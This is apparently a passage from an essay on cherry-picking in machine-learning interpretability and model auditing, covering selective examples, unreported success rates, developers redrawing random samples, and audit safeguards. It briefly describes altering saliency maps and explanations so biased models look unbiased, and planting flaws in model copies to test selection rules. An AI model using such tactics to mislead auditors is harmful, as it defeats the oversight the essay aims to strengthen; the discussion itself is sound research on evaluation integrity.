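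Misleading selection need not be deliberate. Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers often start from an untested intuition about how a network works, and that looking through pictures can serve as a Rorschach test, in which they find what they expected. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into a falsifiable prediction before looking at the results.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the practice of showing a saliency map only for an image's correct label. In her example, a photograph of a Siberian husky produces almost the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "flute". The husky map looks sensible by itself, so a reader who saw only that map would conclude that both the method and the classifier work. Printing the map for one wrong label beside it would take almost no extra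 work. This practice involves choosing which output to explain rather than which input, but it misleads in a similar way.

Interpretability papers rarely publish a success rate, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper, from Anthropic, uses diagrams called attribution graphs to trace the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, answered particular prompts. It reports that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and it calls the published examples success cases and a biased sample. At that rate, six prompts chosen at random would all give satisfying results about once in 4,000 times. Without the stated rate, a reader of six good examples could reasonably assume that the method usually works.

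The figure is approximate, depends on what the researchers found satisfying, and applies to prompts they chose to try, but it still changes how one should read the examples. One example shows the model planning a rhyme before it writes the line. If the analysis is right, this case establishes that the model sometimes plans ahead, however many prompts the researchers discarded. It can't establish how often the model does so, and Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also tried to settle on a case before running experiments to confirm it, which makes it less likely that they kept cases because the experiments happened to succeed.

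Räuker and colleagues recommend testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail, and stating plainly when a method works only in limited cases. An automated rule makes this advice easier to follow, because researchers can fix the rule in advance and publish whatever it selects. The advantage disappears if they try many rules and report only the best result. Suppose they try five rules with four budgets each. If none has any real benefit and the 20 results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test. Researchers have similar freedom when they test attribution methods. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that changing a single widely used setting can change which method comes out best, and propose ranking methods across many settings.

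### When the selector has an interest in the result

A developer who wants approval for a model has a reason to present it favourably. If the model behaves badly on 2% of 10,000 test inputs, she can still show a thousand genuine examples of good behaviour. She could also select those examples with a respected algorithm, if she removed the bad cases from the pool before running it.

Random selection doesn't prevent cherry-picking if the developer can redraw the sample in private. If a model fails on 20% of inputs, a random set of ten contains no failures 11% of the time. A developer who draws 20 such sets has about a 90% chance of finding at least one without failures, which she can then truthfully describe as random.

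In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study cherry-picking among explanations that state what would have to change for a model to decide differently. In their fictional example, a bank truthfully tells a rejected applicant that she would have received a loan with a higher income and two more years of work, but omits that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Hinns and colleagues conclude that an outsider can rarely detect such choices, even with full access to the stated procedure, because its explanations already vary so much without cherry-picking. An auditor can confirm that the procedure produces the published explanation, but not that the provider ran it only once. A provider that also chose which inputs to explain would have even more freedom to cherry-pick.

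The developer may also control the model itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers altered saliency maps while leaving the predictions unchanged, and Hinns and colleagues cite biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked unbiased. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that someone can alter visualisations of what activates a neuron without changing how the network ordinarily behaves. Explanations that look right are therefore weak evidence when they come from someone who could have manipulated them.

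An outside party should choose the inputs in such cases. A developer who knows the inputs in advance can correct the model's behaviour on those alone, so it is safer for her to hand over the finished model before the auditor draws the random seed. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring seeds in advance and setting shared standards for each industry, so that a provider has fewer choices to make in private.

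### Stopping the search too early

A well-organised set of examples can mislead even if everyone is honest and every score is correct. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. A set of examples presented as covering the model's behaviour may have a similar effect and lead the developer to stop investigating.

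The more often a selection rule exposes flaws, the more it should reassure a developer when the selected inputs all look fine. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her model has a serious flaw, and the rule selects ten inputs that all look fine. If the rule exposes such flaws 70% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to 11%. If it exposes them only 10% of the time, the same ten inputs lower the chance only to 28%.

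If a researcher finds no flaws in a random sample of inputs, she can calculate how strong that evidence is. For most selection rules she can't, because nobody knows how often they would expose a flaw. She can estimate this by planting flaws in copies of the model, as Casper and colleagues did, and counting how many the rule reveals. Training the copies takes time, and the estimate holds only for flaws like the planted ones, but without it she can't judge what finding no flaws in the selected inputs implies about the model.

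### Human choice and the available safeguards

These risks are a weak argument for choosing inputs by hand, because a developer who picks her own examples tends to test the failures she has already thought of. Nobody can rerun her judgement on another model to measure what it misses, but others can examine and reproduce the bias of an automated rule.

People have knowledge that isn't built into a selection rule. Rupprecht and colleagues noticed that pedestrians were missing because they knew what a driver should fear. It seems sensible to let people add inputs to an automatic selection, but to require a record of any they remove.

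| Safeguard | Most useful against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample beside the selected set | Errors in the ranking, false reassurance | Both sets miss a rare flaw |
| A published pool, rule and success rate | Cherry-picking | Researchers leave out failed attempts |
| Selection by an outside party | A developer with an interest in the result | The outsider doesn't know where to look |
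| Fresh inputs for confirmation | Inflated scores | The fresh inputs have the same gaps as the old ones |
| A randomised model or shuffled descriptions | Results that do not depend on the model or the description | The result is real but unimportant |

For a developer checking her own model, the random sample probably gives the most benefit for the effort. If she can look at 100 inputs, she might take 70 from the rule and 30 at random, giving up only the rule's 30 lowest-ranked choices. If she finds no problems in the 30 random inputs, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in ten has a problem she can recognise. If she finds a common fault in them that is missing from the other 70, she also learns that the rule is unreliable.

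Researchers who publish a method especially need fresh inputs, because their claim is about inputs nobody has examined yet. They should also report how many cases they tried, which takes one sentence. Disclosure is much less useful when the person making it has something to hide. Regulators and customers should not rely on examples a developer has selected, however good the selection rule, unless someone else controlled the pool of inputs and the draw from it.
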